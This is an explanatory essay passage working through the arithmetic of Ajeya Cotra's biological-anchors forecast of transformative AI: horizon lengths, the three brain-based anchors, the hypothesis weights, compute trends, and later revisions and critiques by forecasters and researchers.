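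Developers can combine all these methods. Cotra thought this would take a lot of infrastructure and experience, so horizons of a few minutes were more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020. Her forecast keeps the probabilities fixed, although a more accurate one would make short horizons more likely over time. She also saw pressure towards longer horizons as researchers moved on to harder tasks. She told Filan that the Atari game programs of 2015 took account of rewards about 7 seconds ahead, while by 2020 the programs for Dota 2 and StarCraft took account of rewards 5 to 10 minutes ahead.

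### How a mixture of horizons averages out

Because H is an average over skills with different horizons, it depends on how the training data divides between them. Cotra describes three views.

On one view, nearly all the training is prediction, and the model then needs very little practice on long tasks, so the average horizon is close to the horizon for predicting text.

A second view is that some fixed share of the training episodes has to be long. If 1% of the episodes last a year, the average is at least 1% of a year, or nearly four days, however short the others are. Cotra found this view the most convincing at first but ended up very unsure.

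The third view is a compromise, in which each longer horizon needs less data than the one before. A fraction q of the episodes goes to one-second skills, q of the rest to ten-second skills, q of what then remains to 100-second skills, and so on up to 10^9 seconds. Skills with a horizon of 10^n seconds get a share of q(1 − q)^n, which adds q(1 − q)^n × 10^n seconds to the average. To get Cotra's results, everything left over at the end has to go to the longest horizon. The average is then

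**H = q(1 + r + r² + … + r^8) + r^9, where r = 10(1 − q)**

For q = 0.8, r is 2:

**H = 0.8 × 511 + 512 ≈ 921 seconds, or about 15 minutes**

For q = 0.2, r is 8:

**H = 0.2 × 19,173,961 + 134,217,728 ≈ 1.38 × 10^8 seconds, or about 4.4 years**

The table adds two other values of q and shows how much the longest episodes, of about 32 years each, contribute.

| q | Average horizon | Share of episodes that last 10^9 seconds | Their share of the average |
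|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 seconds | 1 in a billion | 11% |
| 0.8 | 15 minutes | 1 in 2 million | 56% |
| 0.5 | 25 days | 1 in 500 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 4.4 years | 1 in 7 | 97% |

The average changes so quickly because r is the ratio between one horizon's contribution and the next. When q is 0.9, r is 1 because each horizon is ten times longer than the last but gets a tenth as much data, so all horizons contribute about equally. For any smaller q, the contributions grow with the horizon and the longest episodes soon dominate. Even when q is 0.8, one episode in two million accounts for more than half of the average.

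The result also depends heavily on the longest horizon on the list, especially if q is small. If the longest useful episode lasts 10^7 seconds, or about four months, the average for q = 0.2 falls from 4.4 years to 25 days. For q = 0.8, it falls from 15 minutes to about 4 minutes. Nobody has measured q or knows whether the data would divide in this pattern, so a forecaster can't use this calculation to choose a horizon. But two people who agree that most training is short can still disagree about H by a factor of 100,000 or more.

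### Whether anyone could measure the horizon

In *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, Pablo Villalobos of Epoch AI doubts that forecasters can measure a task's horizon accurately enough to use it. He found theoretical support for a link between horizon and compute when developers train a model directly on the task, but the experimental evidence was inconclusive.

He sees two ways to estimate the horizon. One is to train many models on the task and fit a scaling law, whose coefficient would reflect the horizon. This takes many careful experiments, and Villalobos thought only a handful of organisations could run them. It also works only for training methods that already exist, whereas a forecast has to cover ones not yet invented.

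Later research gives another reason for doubt. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that average game scores don't extrapolate well to larger amounts of compute, although ratings like those used in chess do. It also argues that some reinforcement learning environments have no scaling law, which would mean they have no coefficient to measure.

The other way is to guess the horizon from the nature of the task. Villalobos expects these guesses to be too high, because much of the feedback in a long job comes quickly.

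The commenter who questioned Villalobos about the scaling exponent was Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expected powerful AI much sooner than Cotra did. He split Cotra's median training requirement, which he remembered as about 10^35 FLOP, into 10^16 for running the model, 10^14 for the number of episodes and 10^5 for the horizon in seconds (about 28 hours). Villalobos replied that his doubts were about the horizon.

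Kokotajlo accepted this, though he trusted the scaling laws somewhat more. He suggested that the number of episodes needed might depend on the type of task, and that long tasks might need fewer, especially if the model first learned by imitation. This suggestion was a large part of why his forecast was earlier than Cotra's. It conflicts with the formula, which uses the same K and α for every horizon. If a model needed a tenth as many episodes each time the horizon became ten times longer, the horizon would have no effect on total compute.

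Villalobos didn't think the difficulty ruled out Cotra's approach. He advised forecasters to keep a broad distribution over short, medium and long horizons, since more refined guesses are unlikely to be worth the effort. He would give more weight to the shorter ones, because researchers have often found ways to turn long tasks into short learning problems.

A careful estimator can go a little further by dividing training into phases, as Villalobos also suggested, and adding up the experience in each:

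**Train FLOP = F × (H₁ × D₁ + H₂ × D₂ + …)**

Here H₁ is the horizon in the first phase and D₁ is the number of episodes in it. Suppose the first phase is text, with each word counting as an episode of 0.3 seconds. Cotra's central model needs 6.5 × 10^14 episodes, or about 2 × 10^14 subjective seconds. A year is about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so adding a second phase of six million episodes, each a year long, would only double the total. But if the model needed as many year-long episodes as words, the second phase would take 100 million times as much computation as the first.

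The estimator therefore has to work out how many long episodes a model still needs after learning all it can from short ones. Researchers could start with tasks that give feedback after an hour or a day. Cotra proposed one such test to Filan, using a puzzle game that takes skilled people up to an hour per level and gives no score until they solve it. If a model learned the game with much less computation than an hour-long horizon implies, she would put much more weight on short horizons. Researchers could then repeat the test with longer puzzles, both with and without training the models on text first, to see whether the number of long episodes needed falls as the horizon grows. Without such measurements, the safest course is to calculate a separate date for each range and make clear that the weights used to combine them are a judgement.

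## Calculating training compute and weighting the hypotheses

Cotra's central model performs 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and needs 6.5 × 10^14 feedback episodes, so training takes 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP per second of horizon. The median horizons are 32 seconds, 8.8 hours (about 3.2 × 10^4 seconds) and one year (about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds).

**Short: 10^16 × 32 × 6.5 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^32 FLOP**

**Medium: 10^16 × 3.2 × 10^4 × 6.5 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^35 FLOP**

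**Long: 10^16 × 3.2 × 10^7 × 6.5 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^38 FLOP**

Even the short total is about two billion times the 10^23 FLOP that DeepMind used in the largest training run of 2019, which trained its StarCraft program AlphaStar. With the Chinchilla ratio of 20 episodes per parameter, all three totals would be about nine times larger.

### Why the published medians are lower

Cotra calls these three cases the neural network hypotheses, and the medians she gives for them are lower than the products.

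| Horizon | Product of central values | Published median | Product ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 × 10^32 | 10^31 | 20 |
| Medium | 2 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^34 | 7 |
| Long | 2 × 10^38 | 10^38 | 2 |

She gave each input a probability distribution and combined the distributions, which can produce a different median from multiplying the inputs' medians. Suppose two independent inputs are each equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100. Both have a median of 10, and the median of the nine possible products is 100, which equals 10 times 10. If the highest value of each input is 1,000 instead of 100, both medians are still 10, but the median product is 1,000. A long tail of low values makes the median product smaller.

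Skewed inputs could therefore explain why the published medians are lower, but it isn't clear which inputs are responsible. If the central value of F, P, K or α were too high, all three products would be too large by the same factor, not by 20, 7 and 2. The published medians are about 3.5 orders of magnitude apart, although the horizons are only 3 orders of magnitude apart. Rounding may account for some of this. The misprinted lower end of the long range doesn't explain the discrepancy, because starting that range at 8.8 hours would reduce the long product to about 4 × 10^37, below the published median.

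A reader's comment on *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* gives the report's median number of data points as 22 trillion, about a thirtieth of 6.5 × 10^14. That would make the short-horizon total 7 × 10^30, close to the published figure, but the long-horizon total would be 7 × 10^36, which is far too low. Epoch AI's summary gives 10^32, 3 × 10^34 and 10^37, but only the medium-horizon figure matches the report.

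The exact cause of the gap is unknown. The calculations below use the report's own medians. A factor of 20 matters, but it is small compared with the factor of ten million between the short and long medians.

### The lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor doesn't use a horizon at all. It assumes that a machine can learn about as efficiently as a growing child. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, performs

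**10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP**

This is only ten times the compute used to train AlphaStar. Another reader of *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* assumed that the brain performs 10^14 FLOP per second and calculated that a 30-year-old's brain has performed 10^23 FLOP, less than the 3 × 10^23 that OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

Cotra raised the anchor by a factor of 1,000, to 10^27 FLOP, which she admits is somewhat arbitrary. She had several reasons for a larger adjustment than the factor of ten she used for the model's running cost:

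- Existing models needed far more experience than a person gets, about 100 lifetimes for GPT-3 and 10,000 for AlphaStar.
- A model that has to be larger than a brain also needs more data, so inefficiency in size increases training compute roughly twice over.
- Compared with their natural counterparts, engineered products tend to be 10 to 1,000 times worse in the energy they use, but 1,000 to 100,000 times worse in what it costs to make them. Training a model is more like making a brain than running one.
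- Babies may be born with some knowledge, such as what faces look like, that developers would have to build in or spend computation on teaching.

Even 10^27 FLOP would give a brain-sized model little experience. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, it is enough for 10^11 subjective seconds, or about 3,200 years. Spread over 6.5 × 10^14 episodes, that is 0.00015 seconds per episode, far less than it takes to read a word. The anchor can be right only if a much smaller model is enough or if a large one can learn from far less data than the scaling laws suggest.

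Cotra thought the smaller model was the more plausible route. It would perform 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP per subjective second, have a similar number of parameters, and learn with a horizon of 1 to 10 seconds. At the top of those ranges, the formula gives

**10^12 × 10 × 1,700 × (10^12)^0.8 ≈ 7 × 10^25 FLOP**

In 2020 she thought this quite unlikely, because the model would have to be far more efficient than the brain. Kimi K2 is about this size and can do skilled work, so model size is now a weaker objection to the lifetime anchor.

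### The genome anchor

The genome anchor keeps the brain-based estimate of the compute needed to run the model but takes the number of parameters from human DNA. The genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, and one parameter per byte gives 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, about 400,000 times fewer than in the neural network hypotheses. Evolution searched through compact genomes that grow into brains rather than through all possible brains, and researchers might be able to do something similar.

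Because this resembles evolution's search, Cotra considers only long horizons, from 1 to 32 years. The middle value is about 5.5 years, or 1.7 × 10^8 seconds.

**Episodes: 1,700 × (7.5 × 10^8)^0.8 ≈ 2.1 × 10^10**

**Training compute: 10^16 × 1.7 × 10^8 × 2.1 × 10^10 ≈ 4 × 10^34 FLOP**

Her published median is about 3 × 10^33, about a twelfth of the product, so the gap doesn't always shrink as horizons get longer.

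Taken literally, the anchor requires a design that nobody knows how to build. Each parameter would have to control more than ten million FLOP per subjective second, so researchers would need to understand how a small set of values can specify a brain-sized computation. Gradient descent might also be bad at finding the right values. If such designs were easy to find, developers would probably already be using them to save large amounts of computation.

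Cotra finds another interpretation more convincing. Developers would train an ordinary large network, mostly on short tasks, and the genome would indicate how many long episodes they needed. With 2.1 × 10^10 long episodes out of 6.5 × 10^14, about one episode in 31,000 would be long. Spreading 5.5 years over 31,000 episodes gives an average horizon of about an hour and a half. On this interpretation, the genome anchor is a version of the medium-horizon hypothesis, which explains why the two totals are fairly close.

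She was still somewhat sceptical, because a smaller version of the idea seemed affordable in 2020 and nobody had made it work. Mice have about as much DNA as people. A model with 7.5 × 10^8 parameters that learned to pick up new video games within an hour, and needed one episode per parameter, would take

**10^11 × 3,600 × 7.5 × 10^8 = 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP**

At her 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, this would cost $2.7 million, although she gives $2.25 million. But her formula gives about 28 episodes per parameter for a model this size, which raises the cost to more than $70 million. It is much less surprising that nobody had spent that much on a program for learning video games, so this evidence is weaker than she suggests.

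The number of parameters is also a guess. A byte of DNA is not necessarily equivalent to a parameter, and Cotra did not correct for the parts of the genome unrelated to the brain.

### The evolution anchor

The evolution anchor assumes that developers' methods are no more efficient than natural selection has been since the first animals with neurons. Those animals lived about 600 million years ago, a span Cotra rounds to 10^16 seconds.

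She then estimates how much computation all nervous systems performed at a typical moment. About 10^21 nematodes, which are tiny worms, are alive at any time. If each performs 10^4 FLOP per second, together they perform 10^25. Seven billion people at 10^15 each perform slightly less, 7 × 10^24, and for most of evolutionary history there were few people or none, so the total comes mainly from nematodes.

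**10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP**

Astral Codex Ten gives this anchor as 10^45, which appears to be a mistake.

Developers could probably produce intelligence with less computation than evolution used. The number of animals depended on how many the environment could support, not on how many the search needed, and survival is a noisy test of intelligence. AlphaStar's training used less computation than all animals' nervous systems together performed in one second, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the earliest animals with neurons, which probably resembled tiny jellyfish.

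Cotra nevertheless left the median at 10^41, partly because the total might be too low in other ways. It leaves out whatever came before neurons, and simulating an early animal's DNA might take more computation than simulating its few neurons. She also thought some machine-learning researchers would argue for a higher figure.

The most serious omission is the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. The Earth's surface covers about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so spending 2 × 10^10 FLOP per second on each square metre would double the total. Each square metre would contain about two million worms, so this would allow only 10,000 FLOP per second for each worm's surroundings. If intelligence could evolve only in a more detailed world, rerunning evolution might take many times more than 10^41 FLOP. A much simpler world might also be enough, but nobody knows how simple it could be.

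### Ruling out compute that companies could already afford

Some of these distributions, especially the lifetime anchor's, gave a substantial chance that companies could already have afforded to train a transformative model in 2020. Cotra thought that if this were true, someone would probably have built one, or at least made a lot of money from something close to it. AlphaStar had cost only about $1 million to train, and many companies could have spent far more.

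She therefore set the probability of any total below 10^23 FLOP to zero. Between 10^23 and 10^27, the share of the original probability she kept rose steadily with each order of magnitude, reaching half at 10^25. She made no reduction above 10^27 FLOP, which would have cost about $10 billion at her 2020 price. She then rescaled each distribution so that its probabilities again added up to 100%.

This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon hypothesis's. The other hypotheses lost less than 5% each. The lifetime anchor's median rose from 10^27 to 10^28.

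Rescaling hides how much probability a hypothesis has lost, so its weight has to reflect the loss. If a forecaster had given the lifetime anchor a weight of 7%, removing 30% of its probability would reduce that weight to about 5%. Cotra describes the update against it as almost a factor of two, which is more than a 30% loss implies.

The argument assumes that companies would have known what to build, but Cotra's estimate covers 2020 methods plus whatever researchers could design in two to five years of trying. A transformative model might therefore have been affordable in 2020 even though nobody had yet worked out how to train it. The argument is still a good reason to reduce the probability of low totals gradually, as she did above 10^23, but a weaker reason to rule out all totals below that.

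Later training runs strengthened the case against the lowest totals. Google trained its language model PaLM with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's 2022 summary. PaLM didn't transform the economy either, although its training used 25 times as much compute as AlphaStar's.

### The weights

Next, Cotra estimated how likely each hypothesis was to be right about the minimum compute needed with 2020 methods. A hypothesis could be right about the amount even if its rationale didn't match how the training worked. For example, if a developer succeeded with 10^28 FLOP in a way that had nothing to do with how children learn, the lifetime anchor would still count as correct.

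| Hypothesis | Median FLOP | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 10^28 | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 25% |
| Genome anchor | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 35% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 65% |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 | 10% | 90% |
| None of these | higher | 10% | 100% |

Cotra first asked whether the largest compute estimates would be enough. She gave a 90% chance that the evolution anchor or a hypothesis requiring less compute would work, provided developers had suitable data and environments. She thought 75% would also be defensible, but couldn't see how anyone would justify 50% or less. She believed few experts had considered what a training run that large could do, so most had little basis for ruling out success.

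She gave an 80% probability that training would need no more compute than the long-horizon hypothesis estimated, though she could understand someone choosing one third. That much compute might not be enough if gradient descent got stuck on poor solutions before it found a transformative model, or if the brain and data estimates were much too low. She saw no strong reason to be confident in either possibility. Simple training methods had already produced useful language models, and language seemed to be part of many transformative tasks. Her framework also implied that the models of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, which didn't seem obviously wrong to her.

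She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she started with a horizon of several months for learning efficiently and expected shortcuts to reduce it by a factor of 100 to 1,000, to hours or days. Reaching the short range would require a reduction by a factor of about 100,000 to a million. She still gave the short horizon 20%, partly because several researchers told her that learning to predict what happens next might account for most of the training compute. The long horizon got the 15% that remained of the 80% after she had weighted the hypotheses that require less compute.

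Epoch AI's summary instead lists 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one. The report's figures are the ones to use, because Cotra says the three hypotheses requiring the least compute total 35%, which is true only if the short horizon has 20%.

### How reweighting moves the centre

The running total in the table passes 50% halfway through the medium-horizon hypothesis, so the median of the combined estimate is about 3 × 10^34 FLOP. This figure is approximate because the distributions are wide and overlap.

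A probability-weighted average of the exponents gives a similar answer and makes it easy to try other weights. The 10% assigned to "none of these" has no compute figure, so the average covers only the other 90%.

**(5 × 28 + 20 × 31 + 10 × 33.5 + 30 × 34.5 + 15 × 38 + 10 × 41) / 90 ≈ 34.6**

This corresponds to about 4 × 10^34 FLOP. The next table repeats the calculation with different weights for the three neural network hypotheses. These weights add up to 65% in every row.

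| Short / medium / long | Average exponent | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20 / 30 / 15 (Cotra) | 34.6 | 4 × 10^34 |
| 15 / 30 / 20 (Epoch AI's summary) | 34.9 | 9 × 10^34 |
| 35 / 30 / 0 | 33.4 | 2 × 10^33 |
| 65 / 0 / 0 | 32.2 | 2 × 10^32 |
| 0 / 65 / 0 | 34.8 | 6 × 10^34 |
| 0 / 0 / 65 | 37.3 | 2 × 10^37 |

Using the figures from Epoch AI's summary raises the centre by a factor of only about 2.5, and putting all 65% on the medium horizon changes it even less. But a forecaster who is confident that the horizon is short gets a centre about 100,000 times lower than one who is confident that it is long, even if they agree about the lifetime, genome and evolution anchors.

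Astral Codex Ten says that using the medium horizon alone would barely change the forecast, because the hypotheses requiring less compute lower the average about as much as the ones requiring more raise it. It says it is unclear whether this means the method worked as intended or Cotra was lucky. The balance depends on weights that she chose while considering the medium horizon the most likely, so it isn't independent evidence for that horizon.

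Cotra later moved towards lower compute estimates. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, she gave significant weight to a new "GPT-N" anchor, for language models scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. Its horizon is about one second, so the formula gives 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the short-horizon product. Developers could still use reinforcement learning afterwards, provided it needed far less data than the original training. She also thought a smaller model might be enough to automate AI research.

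*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a reply to the Astral Codex Ten retrospective, argues that estimating the required compute was the hard part of the forecast and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It points out that Kokotajlo, who praised her model, replaced the anchors with his own compute estimates.

Choosing better weights can't correct an error that the neural network hypotheses share. If F and P were both 100 times too high, their three totals would all be too high by a factor of 100^1.8, or about 4,000. That is more than the difference between the short and medium medians.

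## Turning compute into dates and finding which assumptions matter

The weighted hypotheses centre on about 3 × 10^34 FLOP, but the largest training run of 2019 used 10^23. Cotra then projected how quickly developers would close this gap.

### The three trends

Developers can spend more on a training run, buy more computation per dollar as chips improve, and use better algorithms that need fewer FLOP for the same result. Spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar gives the physical compute of a run. Multiplying that by the improvement in algorithms gives effective compute, which makes runs from different years comparable. An algorithm that needs half as many FLOP helps a developer as much as twice as many chips would.

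| Trend | Starting value | Rate | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | Doubles every 2 years | 1% of the largest economy's GDP |
| Computation per dollar | 10^17 FLOP in 2020, 4 × 10^17 in 2025 | Doubles every 2.5 years | 10^24 FLOP |
| Algorithms | 2020 methods | Halve the requirement every 2 to 3 years | A factor of 10 to 100,000, depending on the hypothesis |

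AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train. Cotra expected spending on a training run to grow about a thousandfold from there by 2025, and much more slowly after that. According to Epoch AI, she based the limit of 1% of GDP on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. American GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020, and she assumed it would grow 3% a year. On those figures, spending reaches the limit in about 2042, at around $400 billion for a single training run.

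By 2050 the limit is about $510 billion, and a dollar buys 4 × 10^20 FLOP:

**5.1 × 10^11 dollars × 4.1 × 10^20 FLOP per dollar ≈ 2 × 10^32 FLOP**

If better algorithms halve the requirement every three years from 2025, effective compute in 2050 will be about 320 times physical compute, or 7 × 10^34 FLOP. This is about twice the central requirement, so that requirement becomes affordable shortly before 2050.

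Using the whole distribution, Cotra's model gives about an 8% chance that someone could afford to train a transformative model by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The exact median is 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model's probabilities were too high by early dates, because regulation or other unforeseen obstacles could cause delays, and too low by late dates, because researchers would have decades to find other routes.

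### A formula for the date

A much simpler calculation gives nearly the same median and makes it easier to see the effect of each assumption:

**years = orders of magnitude still needed ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year**

A doubling is 0.30 orders of magnitude, so spending that doubles every 2 years adds 0.15 a year. Computation per dollar adds 0.12, and algorithms that halve the computation required every 3 years add 0.10. The total is 0.37 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.3-fold growth.

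Actual growth has been much faster. Astral Codex Ten reports figures that John Crox compiled from Epoch AI's data in 2025, in which effective compute grows 10.7-fold, or 1.03 orders of magnitude, a year. Physical compute accounts for a factor of 3.6 and algorithms for a factor of 3. The table starts from 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and uses Cotra's published medians for the three horizons.

| Horizon | Median FLOP | Orders needed | Date at 0.37 a year | Date at 1.03 a year |
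|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10^31 | 8 | 2042 | 2028 |
| Medium | 3 × 10^34 | 11.5 | 2051 | 2031 |
| Long | 10^38 | 15 | 2061 | 2035 |

Faster growth brings every date forward and makes the choice of horizon matter less. The short and long medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes about 19 years to cross at the slower rate and about 7 at the faster one.

The formula has no limits and ignores the jump in spending that Cotra expected before 2025. At the slower rate, these two omissions partly cancel. Including the jump and the spending limit gives about 2037, 2049 and 2064, so the medium date hardly changes but the range grows to 27 years. After spending reaches its limit, growth drops to about 0.23 orders of magnitude a year, so each further order takes more than four years.

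Spending would reach the limit much sooner if it grew 2.5-fold a year, about the rate Crox used, rising from $1 billion to $250 billion in six years. If it then stopped growing in 2031 but the other trends continued, the long-horizon date would move from 2035 to about 2037.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table starts from the medium horizon and changes one input in each row. The last column assumes that each year physical compute grows 3.6-fold and algorithms improve threefold, except in the rows about algorithms, where the algorithm assumption differs.

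| Input changed | Date with 2020 trends | Date with faster growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2051 | 2031 |
| Short horizon | 2042 | 2028 |
| Long horizon | 2061 | 2035 |
| Running cost ten times lower | 2046 | 2029 |
| Running cost ten times higher | 2056 | 2033 |
| Scaling exponent of 0.6 | 2049 | 2030 |
| Scaling exponent of 1 | 2053 | 2032 |
| Algorithms halve the requirement every 3 years | 2051 | 2038 |
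| Algorithms improve threefold a year | 2035 | 2031 |
| Algorithms improve sixfold a year | 2031 | 2029 |

With Cotra's exponent of 0.8, a model that takes ten times as much computation to run takes about 63 times as much to train (1.8 orders of magnitude more), because it also needs more feedback episodes. Changing the exponent by 0.2 in either direction matters less, moving the training requirement by about 0.7 orders of magnitude, provided K is refitted so that the line still passes through Chinchilla.

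The horizon is the largest source of uncertainty about the requirement. Suppose a forecaster's typical error is 3 orders of magnitude from the horizon, 1.8 from the running cost and 0.7 from the exponent. If the errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

**√(3² + 1.8² + 0.7²) ≈ 3.6 orders of magnitude**

An error of 3.6 orders of magnitude moves the date by about ten years at the slower growth rate and three and a half years at the faster one. Learning the exact horizon would reduce the error to 1.9 orders of magnitude, while learning both the exponent and the compute needed to run the model would only reduce it to 3.

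An error in the assumed rate of algorithmic progress grows with every year of the forecast. Changing only this rate, from halving the required compute every three years to cutting it to a third every year, moves the date from 2051 to 2035. This 16-year shift is nearly as large as the gap between the dates for the short and long horizons.

### How fast algorithms have improved

Cotra's main source on algorithms was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019, stopping each one when it matched AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. The most efficient needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, and the computation required halved about every 16 months. Cotra also cited a study in which software for a type of mathematical optimisation became twice as fast about every 13 months. Christiano thought an older study of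 six fields was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

She then assumed slower progress, because researchers can work directly on reducing the compute needed to match AlexNet but can't do the same for a model that doesn't exist yet. A transformative model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She expected many readers to disagree with this adjustment, and some to think she should have assumed faster progress instead.

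In the simple formula, the unadjusted 16-month halving time gives a date of 2043, so Cotra's adjustment accounts for about half of the 16-year difference between 2051 and 2035. The other half comes from the source she adjusted, since a 16-month halving time is an improvement of only 68% a year and the later estimate is 200%. Astral Codex Ten attributes the gap between these rates to the choice of task. By 2019 researchers had already found the easy ways to match AlexNet with less compute, but the most advanced language models still had a lot of room for improvement.

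The threefold figure is uncertain too. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated about sixfold a year. They first put models on a single scale of capability, even when no two models had taken all the same tests. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

**score = σ(s × (C − D))**

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%, with 50% when capability equals difficulty. The fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

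They then related capability to training compute F:

**C = k × ln F + b**

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Within a generation, the models differ in size but share the same training recipe, so differences in capability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of

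**e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 a year**

The result is very sensitive to k, because k divides the exponent. Estimating k from the first two LLaMA generations gave improvements of about fivefold and fourfold a year, but the third generation gave twentyfold, which Ho and colleagues found suspicious but couldn't explain. Their estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. When they instead estimated k from all models with known training compute, they got 2.7-fold. This method probably underestimates progress, because newer models tend to have more compute and better algorithms, so it attributes some of the gains from algorithms to compute.

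They also looked directly for later models that reached the same capability with less compute. The annual reduction ranged from twofold to 400-fold depending on the level of capability, with a median of about tenfold. Such comparisons can be unreliable. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly rate continued for a year, it would imply an absurd 5^12-fold improvement.

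The sixfold estimate moves the date in the simple formula from 2031 to 2029, while the 2.7-fold estimate moves it to 2032. Across the full range of estimates, the date varies much more. It would be 2041 with no algorithmic progress, and would have been 2025 with fiftyfold progress a year.

Estimates for some individual inventions are more modest. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits mixture-of-experts designs with a twofold or perhaps threefold gain. It cites measurements by Gundlach and colleagues (2025) in which five other common refinements together added less than 1.5-fold, and guesses that further tricks might add another factor of two. Even the highest of these numbers multiply to only nine. Threefold improvement every year for six years would be a factor of more than 700, so if that trend is right, most of the progress must have come from other changes.

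Algorithmic improvements may save a larger proportion of compute at larger scales. The transformer, the design behind most language models, beats older designs in large models but can do worse in small ones. Ho and colleagues assumed that an improvement saves the same proportion at every scale, because they didn't have enough data to test this. A forecaster who applies their estimate to a requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP extends the assumption far beyond any existing model.

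Using a faster rate of algorithmic progress in Cotra's model also makes her limits on that progress much more important. To reach the requirement by 2035 without faster growth in physical compute, algorithms would have to contribute more than seven orders of magnitude, but her highest limit was five. With a limit of five, the date would be about 2044. With a limit of three, it would stay at 2051, because algorithms improving at her slower rate would already contribute about three orders of magnitude by then. Correcting the rate therefore brings the date forward 16 years, from 2051 to 2035, only if the limit was also too low.

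### Revisions by Cotra and Davidson

In 2022 Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She found short-horizon training more promising, partly because she now thought automating most AI research would be enough for transformative AI. If people needed ten more years to learn how to train an AI scientist, automated researchers that made the field ten times faster could reduce this to one year.

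She also found that a dollar in 2020 bought almost ten times as much computation as she had assumed. At a rate of 0.37 orders of magnitude a year, correcting this would bring the forecast forward by a little under three years, or by about four once spending had reached its limit. Two more years of scaling without a major failure made her slightly more confident that scaling up 2020 methods would eventually work.

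Readers noticed that Cotra's new probabilities rose by about 3.75 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040, then by only 1 point a year until 2050. She replied that the rapid growth in spending couldn't continue for long unless it produced transformative AI. By the 2040s or 2050s, developers might already be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would find it hard to keep raising that amount quickly. She accepted that she might have got the details wrong. One reader agreed that growth would slow eventually, but thought that uncertainty about the timing should make the probabilities change more gradually.

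Her later comments imply about a 25% chance of reaching a milestone much weaker than transformative AI by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032. The 2020 model gave about a 5% chance that training a transformative model would be affordable by 2028, and about 10% by 2031 or 2032.

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), written for Open Philanthropy, added the effect of AI on research. His best guess was that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as an AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. An AI can "readily" do a task if organisations would profit from using it and could make the necessary changes within a year.

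A factor of 10,000 is four orders of magnitude, which would take about 11 years at 0.37 orders of magnitude a year. Davidson expected it to take less time, because AI would do more of the research as it improved and investors would spend more. In his model, each doubling of research input produces 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. If the input grows 2.4-fold in a year, algorithms become 2.4^1.25, or about three, times more efficient. AI that adds to the research input therefore speeds up algorithmic progress, which follows a fixed trend in Cotra's model.

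According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The size of the effect depends on whether researchers' time limits progress. A reader of Cotra's 2022 update thought computation was often the bottleneck. Record results on MATH and MMLU, two of the benchmarks that had surprised forecasters, came from applying fairly simple techniques with enormous amounts of computation, and replacing the researchers would not have made the computers any faster.

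### Early objections to the trends

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the complicated model was mostly a restatement of the assumption that Moore's law would continue, meaning that chips would keep improving rapidly for the same price. If computing becomes cheap enough, someone will eventually be able to afford any amount of it, even enough to rerun evolution.

Under the simple formula, this objection seems too strong. Falling prices supply 0.12 of the 0.37 orders of magnitude gained each year, or about a third. If prices had stopped falling in 2020, the medium-horizon date would move from 2051 to 2066. That is a long delay, but the forecast would still depend on the other two trends. Once spending reached its limit, the forecast would depend much more on prices, so the objection is stronger for the long horizon.

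Nostalgebraist also complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong inputs, since she had researched algorithms least. According to Astral Codex Ten, he was wrong about Moore's law but right that the result depended on one or two poorly supported numbers.

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, published his own version of the model in 2022. He thought Cotra had underestimated algorithmic progress and left out both improvements in the software that runs chips and AI tools that help researchers. His best guess was that better algorithms halved the computation required every 1.3 to 1.6 years. He also thought a model could match people with less computation than the brain performs, because it can learn from more data and doesn't have to save energy as the brain does.

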